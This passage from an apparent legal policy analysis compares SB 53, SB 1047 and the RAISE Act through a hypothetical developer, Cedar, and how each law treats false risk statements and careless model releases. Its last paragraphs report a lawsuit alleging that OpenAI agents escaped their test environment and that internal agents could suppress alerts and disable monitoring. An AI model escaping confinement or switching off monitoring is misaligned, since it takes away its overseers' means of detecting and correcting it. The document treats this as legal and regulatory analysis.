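Under both enacted laws, Cedar can owe up to $1 million for the interview, even though the speaker believed what he said. His claim concerned catastrophic risk and was materially false, and tests of an older model were not a reasonable basis for it. In the careless-release case, Cedar's executives may have acted on the same false belief, but SB 53 sets no penalty for their decision to release the model.

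The rule on statements could, however, let the state punish some careless releases indirectly. Suppose Cedar's quick assessment concludes, "we judge the risk of an autonomous attack to be low". That judgement is arguably one of the "results" Cedar must summarise in its transparency report. Once published, it is a false statement about catastrophic risk, and it was unreasonable because the tests behind it were so weak. The attorney general could seek $1 million for the published conclusion, but not for the testing itself. To win, he would need to prove much the same facts as in a negligence case, with experts explaining what a competent developer would have tested.

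Cedar could avoid this by designing assessments that produce only scores, much as Alder could truthfully report the result of its ten-question quiz. So the careless release is lawful, as the table lists it, only if Cedar's lawyers have edited the report well.

### From the release to the paperwork

Under SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, a court could decide that Cedar should not have released its model. Under the enacted laws, a court would instead decide whether Cedar kept its promises, made reasonable statements and filed its reports.

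Both earlier texts already required developers to write a safety plan and report incidents, so those duties did not replace the rules on release. California and New York removed the rules on release and kept most of the planning and reporting duties. They also added new grounds for penalties. A careless public statement can now lead to a penalty in both states, and in California so can a harmless breach of a developer's own plan.

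In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) defends this approach as a way to avoid both the risk of entrenching bad rules by legislating too early and the risk of leaving the public exposed by waiting. If Cedar were honest, the approach would produce useful evidence, since everyone would learn about the 4 attacks in 50 trials. Verifying Cedar's disclosures would be harder, because SB 53 gives California no express right to inspect the trial logs.

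Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that SB 53 requires companies to do little more than adopt a plan of their choice, be honest about it and follow it. He was criticizing OpenAI for allegedly failing to meet such a low standard, but his description is also a fair summary of the lower half of the table.

California used older laws to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. In the Los Angeles Times, the attorney general's office blames OpenAI's "choice to test models it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta also alleges that the company "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped earlier. Ignoring such signs would suggest recklessness and missing them would suggest negligence, but neither by itself violates SB 53. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face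 rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments, which is closer to what SB 1047 would have required than to anything in SB 53.

OpenAI's disclosures have helped the state make its case. The Associated Press reports that Bonta cites the company's early October announcement that agents it was using internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. If Cedar published its 4 attacks in 50 trials and released the model anyway, California's attorney general could use the transparency report the same way. He would have no SB 53 claim over the release, but he would have written evidence that Cedar knew of the danger.
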